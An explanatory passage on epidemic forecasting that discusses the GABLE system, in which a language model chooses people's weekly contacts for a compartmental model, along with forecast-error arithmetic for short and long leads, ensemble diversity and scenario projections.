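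The parameter θ can't predict the first peak of a new epidemic. In a simulated epidemic, its estimate stayed at zero until growth first began to slow. Because θ reflects everything that slows an epidemic, including people becoming more careful, it is not an estimate of immunity.

### A language model in place of a behaviour curve

Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, modelled the behaviour itself. Their system, GABLE, starts from pre-pandemic contact diaries from France. Each week, a language model receives the policies in force, the state of the epidemic and a description of the person, and selects which of that person's recorded contacts would still take place. The remaining contacts form a matrix between age groups that is used in a compartmental model, whose forecast for the next week goes back to the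 language model.

The researchers made 13 four-week forecasts of hospital admissions in France in the autumn of 2020. GABLE's average WIS was 1,298. The same epidemic model with contacts based on mobility data scored 2,443, and three statistical methods scored between 3,047 and 4,148. GABLE had no advantage one week ahead, scoring 782 against 781 for the best statistical method. The mobility version held contacts at their latest level for all four weeks, so much of GABLE's gain probably comes from letting behaviour respond as the epidemic grows.

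The test covers one wave in one country. The language models were also trained on text written long after 2020, so their forecasts may have drawn on information about how people in France behaved that autumn, even though the researchers withheld later data. However, GABLE made its worst errors just before the second lockdown, when it assumed that the existing rules would continue, which is evidence against a large effect.

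### Short leads, long leads and what-if questions

The scores suggest that a transmission model adds little to a forecast of one or two weeks, partly because the growth rate changes little in that time. In the SIR example, 60% of people are susceptible, Re is 1.2 and the infectious period is four days. If we assume for simplicity that 0.5% of the population is infected each week, Re drops by about 0.01 a week and the daily growth rate by 0.25 percentage points. A method that assumes constant growth would then be about 1% too high after one week and 4% after two, errors too small to distinguish from noise in the data. After eight weeks it would be 75% too high.

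By this argument, mechanistic models should have done better as the lead time grew in 2015–16, but they did worse. Influenza is a special case because statistical models can learn the usual shape of a season from many earlier ones. Mechanistic models usually start afresh each season, as described in *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting*. In the North Carolina result, learning from past seasons brought the largest gain, which fits this explanation. A new pathogen has no past seasons to learn from, so knowledge of how epidemics work should help more. Applying that knowledge still requires a good estimate of the susceptible share, which case reports alone often can't provide.

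A mechanistic model can also improve a combined forecast without being the most accurate model in it. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) argues that combined forecasts benefit from models whose errors are independent, but that teams and organisers mostly reward accuracy alone. Suppose a model has a typical error of 20 admissions. Averaging it with an equally accurate model reduces the error only to 19.5 if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging it with a less accurate model, with a typical error of 25 but independent errors, reduces the error to 16. Consistent with this, when Reich and colleagues recalculated their weights after the 2017–18 season, two of Columbia's filter models joined those with meaningful weight for the seasonal targets.

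Mechanistic models have their clearest advantage in answering what-if questions. A model that extrapolates admissions can't estimate the effect of a vaccine or a school closure unless its training data include similar interventions. The filter for Haiti could compare the epidemic with and without vaccination because vaccinated people had their own compartments. Representing interventions explicitly also lets GABLE simulate different lockdown dates. The CDC uses scenario models for its seasonal outlook. Its *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* concludes that they gave decision-makers useful ranges, but stresses that the outlook was not a forecast.

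Forecasting exercises can't directly test scenario projections, because at most one scenario happens and the others have no observed counts to compare with. A model with a good WIS tracks the epidemic under the policies in force, but it can do that with the wrong values of S and β, and those values determine its predictions for untried policies.
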